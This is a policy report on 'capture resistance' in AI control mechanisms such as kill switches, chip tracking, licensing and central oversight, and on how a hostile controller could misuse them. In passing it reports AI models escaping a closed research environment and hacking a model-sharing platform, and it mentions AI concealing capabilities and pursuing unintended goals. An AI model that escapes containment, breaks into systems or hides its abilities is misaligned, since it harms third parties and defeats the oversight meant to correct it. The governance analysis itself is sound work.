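# Capture resistance as a design criterion for AI control mechanisms

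## What capture resistance means and which controls it is applied to

Governments and companies are building mechanisms to control advanced artificial intelligence, such as powers to switch models off, systems that track AI chips, licences, and central bodies that oversee the leading developers. A mechanism is capture-resistant to the extent that it still protects the public, or at worst does limited harm, when someone hostile, corrupt or authoritarian controls it. Using capture resistance as a design criterion means asking, before building a mechanism, what such a person would do with it.

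In a hypothetical example of capture, a country sets up an AI Safety Office and gives it a switch that can cut off any large AI model, or any single customer of one, within minutes. In four years the Office uses the switch once, against a model that is helping people break into hospital computers. Then a new government takes over and appoints a loyalist as director, while the law and the technology stay the same. A week before the next election, the Office cuts off a newspaper that uses a model to search leaked documents, officially because of a security risk. Meanwhile, a model made by a friend of the ruling party starts helping people break into hospital computers, and the Office leaves it running.

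A control mechanism is captured when control of it passes, in law or in fact, to someone who uses it for ends other than its stated purpose. Its controller is whoever can operate it at a given time, such as an official, an agency, a company or a group of signers, and a hostile controller is called a captor.

Some supporters of AI regulation also worry about capture. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made an early and detailed case for governing AI through the hardware it runs on, but warned that such governance could "entrench authoritarian regimes". *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) formally models what happens when a new government inherits its predecessor's safeguards. In the model, lawmakers set safeguards, agencies adopt standard procedures for AI-assisted decisions, and then a successor takes over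 who may be autocratic. Standard procedures make open violations easier to spot, but they also let the successor learn which actions pass review. Once the rules already deter blatant abuse, increasing auditing and standardisation together can raise the danger. The model covers agencies that use AI to decide cases, not agencies that control AI developers, and its result follows from assumptions rather than data. But the mechanism carries over easily enough to controls on developers, because a hostile director could use a written list of grounds for a shutdown to choose which ground to cite.

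### The four controls

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are numbers that encode the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, and running the finished model to get answers is called inference (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary). Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute. According to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

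Remote shutdown lets a controller stop a model from a distance. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, November 2026) describes switches at the level of chips, data centres, the network, and the software that gives customers access. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or many. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would require the largest developers to keep the ability to stop inference, suspend a single account, or shut a system down entirely. The Secretary could order them to take these steps after a serious incident. The official with the legal authority to order a shutdown and the engineer who can carry it out may work for different bodies, a point that *The Law of Stop* (2026)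 makes about stopping powers in general. A government may not need a purpose-built switch. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts how an export-control order in June 2026 led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models.

Compute tracking follows the specialised chips used to train frontier models. Training one takes thousands of these chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, and very few companies can make them, so hardware is much easier to watch than data or software. In the registry that Sastry and colleagues describe, chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors look for missing chips. A related method, location verification, helps a regulator determine where a chip is. Its immediate appeal in the United States is in fighting smuggling. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers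 took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tracking alone only provides information, but it becomes a shutdown power if the chips also carry an on-chip operating licence, a signed permission that a chip must hold and renew to keep working at full speed.

Under licensing, a developer needs the regulator's permission before training or releasing a powerful model, and applies by submitting its test results and security plans. The regulator can grant the licence, refuse it, attach conditions or revoke it later. A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so a rule about training needs a proxy for danger, usually compute. A US executive order of 2023, which a later administration revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup>, as Heim and colleagues note. A licensing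 rule could use the same kind of threshold, though neither of these rules requires a licence.

Under centralised oversight, one body supervises the leading developers as a group. In a mild form, the body collects test results, incident reports and notice of large training runs. In a strong form, it can veto a run, or it directs a single joint project that replaces several competing ones. Even the mild form gathers every developer's secrets in one place, and Sastry and colleagues expect commercial and foreign spies to find it an unusually attractive target.

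Once other people have copied the weights of an open-weight model, its developer can no longer shut it down, and a controller who wants to stop it must target the chips or the network instead. Concern about open weights therefore pushes designers towards hardware controls, which can also affect everything else that people run on the same chips.

### Three kinds of captor

Economists usually have the regulated industry in mind when they write about capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes its definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom regulatory capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. AI looks prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn for advice to the companies that have it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial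 Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of this requires bribery. Universities, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies also stand to lose business to AI, and any of them might press a central regulator to hold it back. An industry captor rarely needs to operate the control itself, because it gains from licence conditions that established firms can meet and newcomers cannot, or from a regulator who keeps finding reasons not to act. The literature on AI controls is open to similar suspicion. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the Sastry paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues told readers that several of its co-authors worked at OpenAI and called the resulting doubts about bias healthy.

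A political leader or faction that takes office also gains the control that comes with it. Peterson draws on research into democratic backsliding, which finds that leaders who weaken democracies today often keep to legal forms. Such a captor may want to silence critics, punish disloyal companies, or reserve the best models for its own security services. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a qualitative comparison of AI systems that have aided authoritarian practices, found that centralised systems under executive direction often escape formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions. Those are systems that governments use on people, but the finding is at least a warning that a control over AI models might also end up under executive direction without formal oversight.

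The remaining captor takes over the technical channel. This might be a foreign intelligence service that steals a signing key or an engineer who sells one, and the lawful controller may not notice for some time. In *Who controls the off switch?*, the security engineer Ross Anderson worried about this risk with electricity meters. Energy companies wanted remote off switches in hundreds of millions of homes so that they could move customers who did not pay to prepayment. A hostile government agency could use the same switches to cut off another country's electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite that work when they discuss disabling AI chips remotely, and they add another possible intruder, an AI system that pursues goals its makers never intended.

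A defence against one captor can be useless against another. Strong cryptography keeps out thieves but doesn't constrain a minister who lawfully holds the key. Public consultation reveals a minister's plans but also gives industry lawyers a chance to argue for their side.

### What a seized control should still do, and four questions to ask of it

Capture resistance means that a control mechanism still protects the public when a hostile party controls it. Saying that the mechanism "stays effective when seized" is ambiguous, because the phrase also describes a control that works well for its captor. A switch with unforgeable keys and tamper-proof chips, for example, is just as hard to evade after the wrong person gets hold of it. Capture resistance therefore differs from security in the engineering sense, because making a control harder to break makes it safer from intruders but also more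 useful to a government that has turned on its critics.

No mechanism can force an unwilling holder to protect anyone, so in practice capture resistance is a matter of degree. Four questions help to measure it. The literature has no agreed test, and these questions are this report's own way of organizing the debate.

*Added power* is what a captor can do with the mechanism that it could not do without it. A government that can already send police into any data centre gains less from a remote switch than one that must first get a judge's approval, or one whose target is abroad.

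*Selectivity* is how far a controller can act against chosen people or firms instead of everyone alike. A captor has less to gain from abusing a switch that can only turn off a whole model, because doing so also hits the captor's own supporters. Honest use of such a switch also harms bystanders, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. A more selective control can spare bystanders in a real emergency, but it also makes it possible for a captor to single out one newspaper.

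*Lost protection* is the safety benefit that disappears when a captor refuses to use the mechanism or exempts its friends. It is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens.

*Reversibility* is how quickly, and by whom, a misuse can be undone. An appeal to the captor hardly counts.

A public register of large AI chip clusters, with their owners and locations, gives a captor some power, chiefly a convenient list of places to raid or tax, but everyone else has the same list. The captor still needs other means to hurt anyone on it. If the captor leaves out a friend's data centre, the public loses part of its protection, though rivals and journalists can compare the entries with chip sales and power use and may notice the gap. Others can correct a false entry from their own copies. Nobody can undo the disclosure itself, which is a reason to keep small owners off the register. Sastry and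 colleagues likewise asked how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could misuse a chip registry.

Now suppose a chip maker, at a government's request, hides a switch in every chip it sells. The added power is very large, since the holder can stop computers in places its police cannot reach. If the switch can target each chip by its own identifier, selectivity is nearly perfect, and the captor can pass off an attack as a hardware fault. The lost protection is invisible, because people who never knew of the switch cannot complain that nobody used it against a dangerous model. Only the captor can reverse an attack, because victims cannot challenge an order they don't suspect exists. An intruder who finds the switch gains the same power without holding public office.

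### Why the criterion conflicts with speed and force

The register does well in this comparison, but it cannot stop anything, which emergency controls must be able to do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives as examples of emergencies a data centre running an AI system that is out of control, and a large cyberattack in which the attacker uses AI. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, argues that a company that spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people, and wants governments to be able to shut down systems at several companies at once. That is reasonable if the danger is real, but such a switch would be fast because it leaves out the people who might have objected.

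Electricity meters offer a small precedent. Energy companies said they wanted the remote switch to avoid the hassle and delay of going before a judge for court orders against customers who did not pay, according to the 2010 post that introduced Anderson's paper on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

The AI Kill Switch Act openly makes a similar trade. A company that receives a shutdown order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no answer by then, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is sensible for a runaway model, which should not keep running while the order is disputed. But for the newspaper in the invented case, the 48 hours and five days add up to the full week left before the election,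 and the bill gives the right to petition to the company that receives the order, not to its customers.

Designers can slow a captor down by splitting control among several people. Threshold authorisation is a rule that an action needs the approval of at least k out of n independent signers. A captor then needs k signers to misuse the switch, but only n − k + 1 to block a shutdown the public needs. With five signers and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. With a threshold of four, misuse takes four corrupt signers and obstruction takes two. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed group, raising the threshold makes obstruction easier by as many signers as it makes misuse harder. Honest signers also take time to reach, and *The Law of Stop* adds that every extra person with stopping authority is one more person for an attacker to impersonate.

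A designer can also change the default state, meaning what happens when nobody acts. An ordinary off switch leaves the system running until someone orders a stop. With an on-chip operating licence, the chips slow down or stop unless someone renews their permission. This protects against a controller who is asleep or unreachable in a crisis. But it also lets a captor shut down a critic's data centre by withholding a renewal, without issuing an order that a court could examine. Shielding a friend's dangerous model becomes harder, because the captor has to keep renewing its permission.

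## The cases for and against building central controls

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether anyone should build a central control at all. Arguments over signers and default states start from the premise that somebody should. Supporters think some AI disasters would be permanent, so a society with no working control risks more than one whose control is captured. Opponents expect any control to outlast the people who built it, and would rather not leave it for whoever governs next.

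### The case for building controls before a crisis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks the reader to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might close physics departments or confiscate glass, but other people would rediscover the method, and a few of them would use it whatever the punishment.

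His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

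Bostrom argues that waiting until a particular danger comes into view could be too late, because a control takes years to build and make reliable, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. International agreement is even slower. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. He therefore considers building the capability early and leaving it mostly unused. His example is a surveillance system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck and software passes suspicious footage to human officers. He calculates that watching the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

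Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a cruder one begun in a panic. He gives no verdict on the overall balance, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

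Nick Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might produce a "black ball", an invention that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but his argument needs adjusting before it supports an AI switch. In his example, people can make nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries, so the police have to watch everyone. A controller who watches the scarce chips used in frontier training can leave most people alone, but only for as long as dangerous models need those chips. Controlling an open-weight model that could do serious damage from an ordinary computer would be much closer to policing glass and batteries.

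ControlAI argues directly for shutdown switches at three levels. Inside a company, an engineer who sees a model going wrong could stop it at once. A national regulator could stop several companies' systems together. At the international level, a leader with evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of compute was catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders, and all of them would shut down systems trained with about that much compute. ControlAI cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a precedent, whose operators send test messages every hour. It proposes a similar drill for AI, a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. The international switch would be fairly hard to use against a single critic, since it acts on every system above a level of compute. ControlAI describes no such limit on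 the national switch.

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, put forward the British version of the proposal. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he says that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and calls the gap between such threats and the country's preparedness "untenable".

Supporters also point to what governments do without a purpose-built control. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down the two Anthropic models in June. Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would replace that with a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it down fully. The supporters' best argument about capture is probably that if the government is going to coerce AI companies anyway,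 the companies are better off with rules they can hold it to. Officials in a hurry will use whatever statute is available, and one written for another purpose is unlikely to contain suitable rules about notice, proportion or appeal.

### The case against arming the next government

The US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, after the declaration, Dwarkesh Patel published a Dwarkesh Podcast essay on who should control AI, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that people who worry about AI safety have been naive about regulation. He writes that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" can mean whatever a government wants, and that a law based on them hands a power-hungry leader "a fully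 loaded bazooka".

Patel gives three invented examples of officials stretching the meaning of words. A model tells users that the administration's tariffs are misguided, so officials call it manipulative and block its release. Another model refuses to help with mass surveillance, and officials call it a threat to national security. A developer trains a model to refuse orders that break the constitution, and officials call that an "autonomy risk". Patel also has a real precedent. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the US government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency took that to cover every phone record in America, because some of them might prove useful, and ran the programme for years with a secret court's approval.

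Sobel's amendment is a good test of the worry because it defines "catastrophic risk". Under Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of a relevant computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. This rules out the tariff example, since a chatbot with unwelcome opinions doesn't break into a network. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of contributing to "significant degradation" of the country's intelligence capabilities, and the amendment also covers AI that a human hacker uses as a tool. A minister embarrassed by a leak could claim that a model had helped the leaker break into a protected network,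 and order a shutdown that would also cut off newspapers that use the model.

Some triggers in the American bill would be hard for officials to invent. They include at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Another trigger, an AI's efforts to conceal its capabilities, is much easier to allege, because the accusation is about something the model did not show. Careful drafting can therefore meet part of Patel's objection, but it gives up some protection, since a switch that can't be used until ten people have died can't prevent those deaths.

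In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues against licensing. He points out that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. Employees of the licensed companies can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build better models, an advantage that matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

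People who want power then have a strong reason to seek access to powerful models. They can steal the weights, train a model of their own for perhaps $100 million (Howard's 2023 figure), or seek jobs at the companies that hold the models or the agencies that license them. Howard thinks the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Some researchers also fear AI-enabled coups, in which a few people with sole control of powerful models use them to seize a state.

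Howard argues that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, liability law can deal with it and licensing is merely wasteful. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, licensing gives control of it to a few companies and officials. He would rather regulate how people use models. The law would punish harmful uses, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and make operators disclose when they connect AI to critical infrastructure. The models themselves would stay open, because he believes that most people are not malicious and that many defenders with good tools will beat a few attackers.

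Howard also doubts that a society could change its mind later. He borrows a comparison with leaded petrol, which solved a real problem with engines, was very profitable, and took decades to get rid of. In an interview with Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball gave a milder version of the same warning, saying that premature rules can cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent.

### How each side answers the other

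Supporters of central controls can use Patel's own evidence. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two laws that had nothing to do with AI: a 2018 power meant to keep the Chinese company Huawei's components out of American weapons, and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Truman wanted for steel mills and ammunition factories during the Korean War. Patel adds that the federal government controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, oversees antitrust enforcement, and has contracts with the large companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. Supporters can argue that a government with this much leverage gains little from a formal switch, but Patel concludes that officials who stretch unrelated laws this far would do worse with a law aimed at AI.

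These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the old laws and a new switch have different effects. The designation is visible to everyone and works by reducing the company's business, and Patel thinks Anthropic could survive it. A switch that can suspend a single account takes effect within minutes and may harm nobody except that customer. It would let even a government that can already ruin a developer act faster and more selectively. The export-control order in June came closer to a switch, since it took two models offline, but it applied to whole models rather than single accounts.

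Howard's essay has aged less well. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026, according to Politico, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rules about medical or financial applications would not have covered an experiment inside a laboratory. Howard could answer that an experiment is also a use, but then his rules about use would have to cover much of development. He also told regulators that they had time, citing an estimate, now hard to take seriously, that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%.

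The American bill might have missed the incident too. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* points out that the draft exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It also objects that a mandatory switch is a deliberate weakness, which attackers will look for and eventually find. The chip maker Nvidia says much the same about switches in hardware. That objection seems overstated for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can already turn the model off, and so can an intruder with deep enough access. The objection is stronger if the law requires a new remote channel to a government office, or if power grids and banks come to depend on models that one order can stop.

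Supporters have a partial answer to the concern about capture by industry. *Ninety-five theses on AI* holds that safety testing and disclosure for training runs above $100 million are neither regulatory capture nor a serious barrier to entry, since the compute costs so much more than they do. That is convincing for testing and disclosure, but not for licences, because a board can refuse a licence to an applicant it wants to keep out, however much the applicant spends on compliance.

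The opponents also disagree with each other about open models. Howard expects them to spread power. Patel expects them to help the state, which can run an open model if every leading company refuses to assist with surveillance. In a calculation similar to Bostrom's, he estimates that having an AI model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, and that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. He says that, if so, refusing to build central controls won't keep a government weak. He proposes laws against government use of AI for surveillance and censorship, and bans on specific destructive uses. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, but he doesn't know how to design it so that it won't tempt a despot.

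Supporters argue mainly from irreversibility, but it also counts against their case. Bostrom writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Any assessment should weigh the risk of permanent tyranny against the risk of permanent catastrophe. This matters most for the international switch, and a purely national one may not achieve much. When the British government rejected Sobel's idea in September 2026, the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), explained that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still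 run it or build another. Supporters can meet this objection by making the switch international, but that would give more power to anyone who captured it.

Bostrom's hope that a careful project will pre-empt a reckless one also has a gap, because a government that gains a new switch keeps its old statutes unless the new law repeals them or makes the switch the only lawful route. A government that turns down a switch may still seek other powers. In October 2026 the British government proposed its own addition to the same bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complained that the addition would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

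### A decision rule, and where the two sides part

A simple rule makes the disagreement easier to see. Let p be the chance that a captor holds the control. Let the benefit be the harm that an honest controller would prevent with it, allowing for the chance that no emergency comes and that the switch fails. The added harm is what a captor would do with the control, minus what the same captor would have done without it. Then a government should build the control if

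(1 − p) × benefit > p × added harm.

Suppose the benefit is 100 units and a captor who holds the control can do 400 units of harm. The table shows how the answer depends on p and on the harm the captor could do without the control. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of capture | Harm possible without the control | Added harm | (1 − p) × benefit | p × added harm | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
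| 10% | 100 | 300 | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| 40% | 100 | 300 | 60 | 120 | No |
| 40% | 350 | 50 | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| 70% | 350 | 50 | 30 | 35 | No |

Building the controls is worthwhile only if p, the chance of capture, is less than the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the added harm. This threshold is 25% when the captor starts out weak and about 67% when the captor is already strong, because capture adds less harm in the second case. But capture is usually more likely where rulers already have more power, and in a dictatorship p is close to 100%, so the expected benefit nearly vanishes.

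If an honest controller could prevent a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm, and the added harm from capture stayed at 300, building the control would be justified as long as the chance of capture was below 97%. Someone who worries mainly about extinction sees the stakes roughly this way. If the captor could use the control to set up a permanent tyranny, which would also do 10,000 units of harm, the limit falls to 50%.

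The rule also treats not building as worth zero, which Bostrom would dispute. In the second row of the table, building has an expected value of 60 − 120, or −60. Suppose that without a designed control there is an even chance that a crisis leads the government to improvise one, with a benefit of 60, an added harm of 500 and the same 40% chance of capture. The improvised control is worth 36 − 200, or −164, so not building has an expected value of half that, or −82. Building the designed control, at −60, is then the less bad choice, but only if it prevents the improvised one.

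The two sides, then, disagree partly about how likely capture is, and neither offers a number. ControlAI's case for the switch doesn't discuss capture. Bostrom calls it a serious possibility, and Patel can't imagine that would-be despots will leave such a law alone. Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of capture is 3% a year, and nobody ever wins the control back, the chance that a captor holds it is 14% after five years and 46% after twenty. With the 25% limit from the table, the control is worth having for nine years but not in the tenth. This supports an expiry date, provided that a captor can't extend it.

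People also disagree about how much power each control adds. A chip register adds far less than a switch that works on individual customers. Patel's answer also depends on how many companies can build the best models. He expects many competitors at each level of the industry, but if only one company could build armies of robots, he would not want it to stay in private hands. Someone who expects AI to end up with one or two developers therefore has a reason to want public control, and by his own account Patel would share it if he expected the same.

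Dividing control can lower p in the rule. Suppose a captor has a 30% chance of winning over any one signer. A switch with a single signer then fails the 25% test. If the switch needs three signers out of five, and the captor wins or loses each of them independently, the chance of capture drops to about 16% and the switch passes. If one president appoints all five and can dismiss them, the chance may stay at 30%. Bostrom thinks there may be "no fundamental barrier" to a surveillance system that works well and still resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve that in practice.

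Courts help mainly by reducing the added harm, if they act quickly. Sobel's amendment requires the minister to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order, and it lets the High Court cancel requirements and award compensation. However, the right to apply to the court covers the enforcement powers, such as closing a building, and not the original order, so a company that obeyed at once might have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Patel's phone records example is less encouraging, because a court reviewed that programme in secret and approved it.

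## The case for controls that no single holder can misuse

Some people agree with supporters that society needs controls on AI, and with opponents that a bad controller will eventually hold them. They would still build the controls, but design each one to limit how that controller could misuse it. The idea comes from writing about constitutions and is much older than AI.

### The knave principle

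In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. He thought it strange that this should be true in politics but "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. He explained that a person acting alone fears disgrace, but a member of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves it, and soon stops caring what opponents think. An assembly also decides by majority, so once self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if nobody in it cared about the public. If a committee controls an AI switch, five colleagues from one party may therefore behave worse together than any of them would alone.

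James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution, explained how to build a government on this assumption. Officials in each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that ambition counteracts ambition. They should have as little say as possible in appointing officials in other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay. Dividing power between the states and the national government, and then among the branches of each, gives the public a "double security". Madison still wanted an effective government, and wrote that "you must first enable the government to controul the governed" and then oblige it to control itself.

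The economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) later explained why a designer should plan for knaves even if most officials are decent. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules*, they compare a constitution to a building contract. A customer picks a builder she trusts, but her lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because its purpose is to protect her if he turns out to be one.

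The main argument for such controls is that bad behaviour does more harm than equally unusual good behaviour does good. Suppose half of all monopolists restrict output to maximise profit, and the other half produce as much as a competitive market would. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the missing output. A monopolist who withheld half as much as the profit-maximisers would cause a quarter of the loss that each of them causes, but the average loss across the two groups is half. A single monopolist would match that average by withholding about 71% as much as a profit-maximiser. The argument therefore supports planning for someone worse than average, but not for the worst person imaginable. Nobody has shown that misuse of AI controls follows the same curve. It seems plausible, though, that cutting off every newspaper does more than ten times the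 harm of cutting off a tenth of them, because in the second case readers can turn to the rest.

Brennan and Buchanan also expect powerful offices to attract the people who most want power, much as the highest bidder for a monopoly is likely to be whoever plans to exploit it most. A stronger AI switch may therefore make capture more likely as well as more harmful.

Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, agree that rules made for angels fail badly among knaves, while rules made for knaves only lose some efficiency among angels. But they argue that Buchanan still relies on angels to write and enforce the constitutional rules, whereas Hume relied on knaves throughout. An expiry date on an AI control also relies on angels unless someone, such as a rival company or an opposition party, has a selfish reason to insist on it.

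### Writing AI law for an unfriendly government

Engineers say a system degrades gracefully when it keeps working after a part fails, as when an aeroplane lands with a dead engine. Asterisk's essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* (2026) applies this idea to American AI law. It argues that because the Biden and Trump administrations both ran AI policy mainly through the executive branch, the policy is only as durable as the executive's goodwill. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order on AI in its first week. The essay connects this with signs of democratic decline, including retaliation against Anthropic, lawsuits against the press and threats to broadcasters' licences. It concludes that good policy should be "user-agnostic", meaning that the people who write it should not count on their allies staying in power.

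One of its two examples is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress. An engineer who finds dangerous abilities in a model during testing may have no protected way to report them, because most existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking and few laws cover AI. The bill would protect workers who report a danger they reasonably believe to be real. If the Department of Labor does not decide a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the worker can take it to federal court. A hostile department can therefore delay a case but can't block it by refusing to decide. It could still reject the complaint hastily, but its decision would be on the record. A company fighting a shutdown order can't wait 180 days, so a shorter limit, like the five days in the AI Kill Switch Act, would suit that case better.

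The other example is technical expertise outside the executive. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995, and Asterisk suggests reviving it. A more ambitious plan would base a network of experts at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to help state attorneys general. That plan looked weaker within weeks, after the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that the president had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner without cause (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling also applies to other multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains, although the court did not let the president remove a governor of the Federal Reserve.

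This also counts against the essay's claim that establishing an institution by statute helps it survive a change of government. A statute had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause since 1914. A revived technology office would be safer from the president because it would belong to Congress.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies six questions from political theory to six existing arrangements that govern AI or have been proposed as models for governing it. Three of the questions bear on capture: whether the people affected can challenge and overturn decisions (contestability), whether power sits at the lowest level that can use it effectively (subsidiarity), and whether the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails (resilience). Rost rated contestability strained or failing in five of the six cases. Resilience seemed to depend more on good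 design. Rost rated the UK's AI Security Institute poorly on resilience because a minister had created it without legislation and its mandate changed twice in 15 months, though its open-source testing software survived those changes. Rost rated the EU's AI Act higher because national authorities can compensate for one another, although by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both required authorities.

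One person made all the ratings, and six cases can't separate the effect of good design from that of AI capability. The ratings also measure how well an institution can do its job, which is different from how little a captor could do with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, rates as strong at correcting dangerous products because it can order recalls, a power that a captor would want. Its resilience rates as strained, partly because it lost about 15% of its workforce, but a government that wants less protection can make such cuts itself.

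### The design tools

A designer who expects a bad controller has seven main tools. Each helps with some of the four questions, but most make the answer to another question worse.

Giving a control a narrow purpose limits the power it adds. A law can list the emergencies that justify an order, the systems it may reach and the steps it may require. Technical limits are firmer, since a system that can only count chips can't switch them off, however a minister reads the law. The FDA agrees in advance with makers of AI medical devices which later changes are acceptable, and any other change requires a new review. Rost considers this advance agreement the most transferable idea in the six cases. An AI shutdown law could likewise fix its triggers in advance, but it would then offer no protection in an emergency that nobody had listed.

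Under divided authority, one office might propose an order, a second approve it and a third carry it out. This reduces the power a captor gains, because someone who holds one office can do little alone. It can also increase the protection lost to capture, because a captured office may be able to obstruct the others.

Automatic expiry improves reversibility because misuse ends without anyone having to defeat the captor. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that a Roman dictator held emergency powers for at most six months, and that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost also cites research which found that the mechanisms for ending emergency powers are weaker than those for granting them. An AI law could make each order expire after a few days and the whole power expire after a few years, and have a body other than the controller decide on renewal.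 The expiry has to apply to the controller's powers and orders, because an on-chip operating licence that expires hurts the target instead.

Treating all subjects equally reduces selectivity. A pause can cover every model above a published level of compute, for example, as in ControlAI's international switch. This also reduces lost protection, because exempting a friend's model would openly break the rule. But a captor may be able to set the level so that only one company reaches it, and an honest controller has to stop companies that have done nothing wrong.

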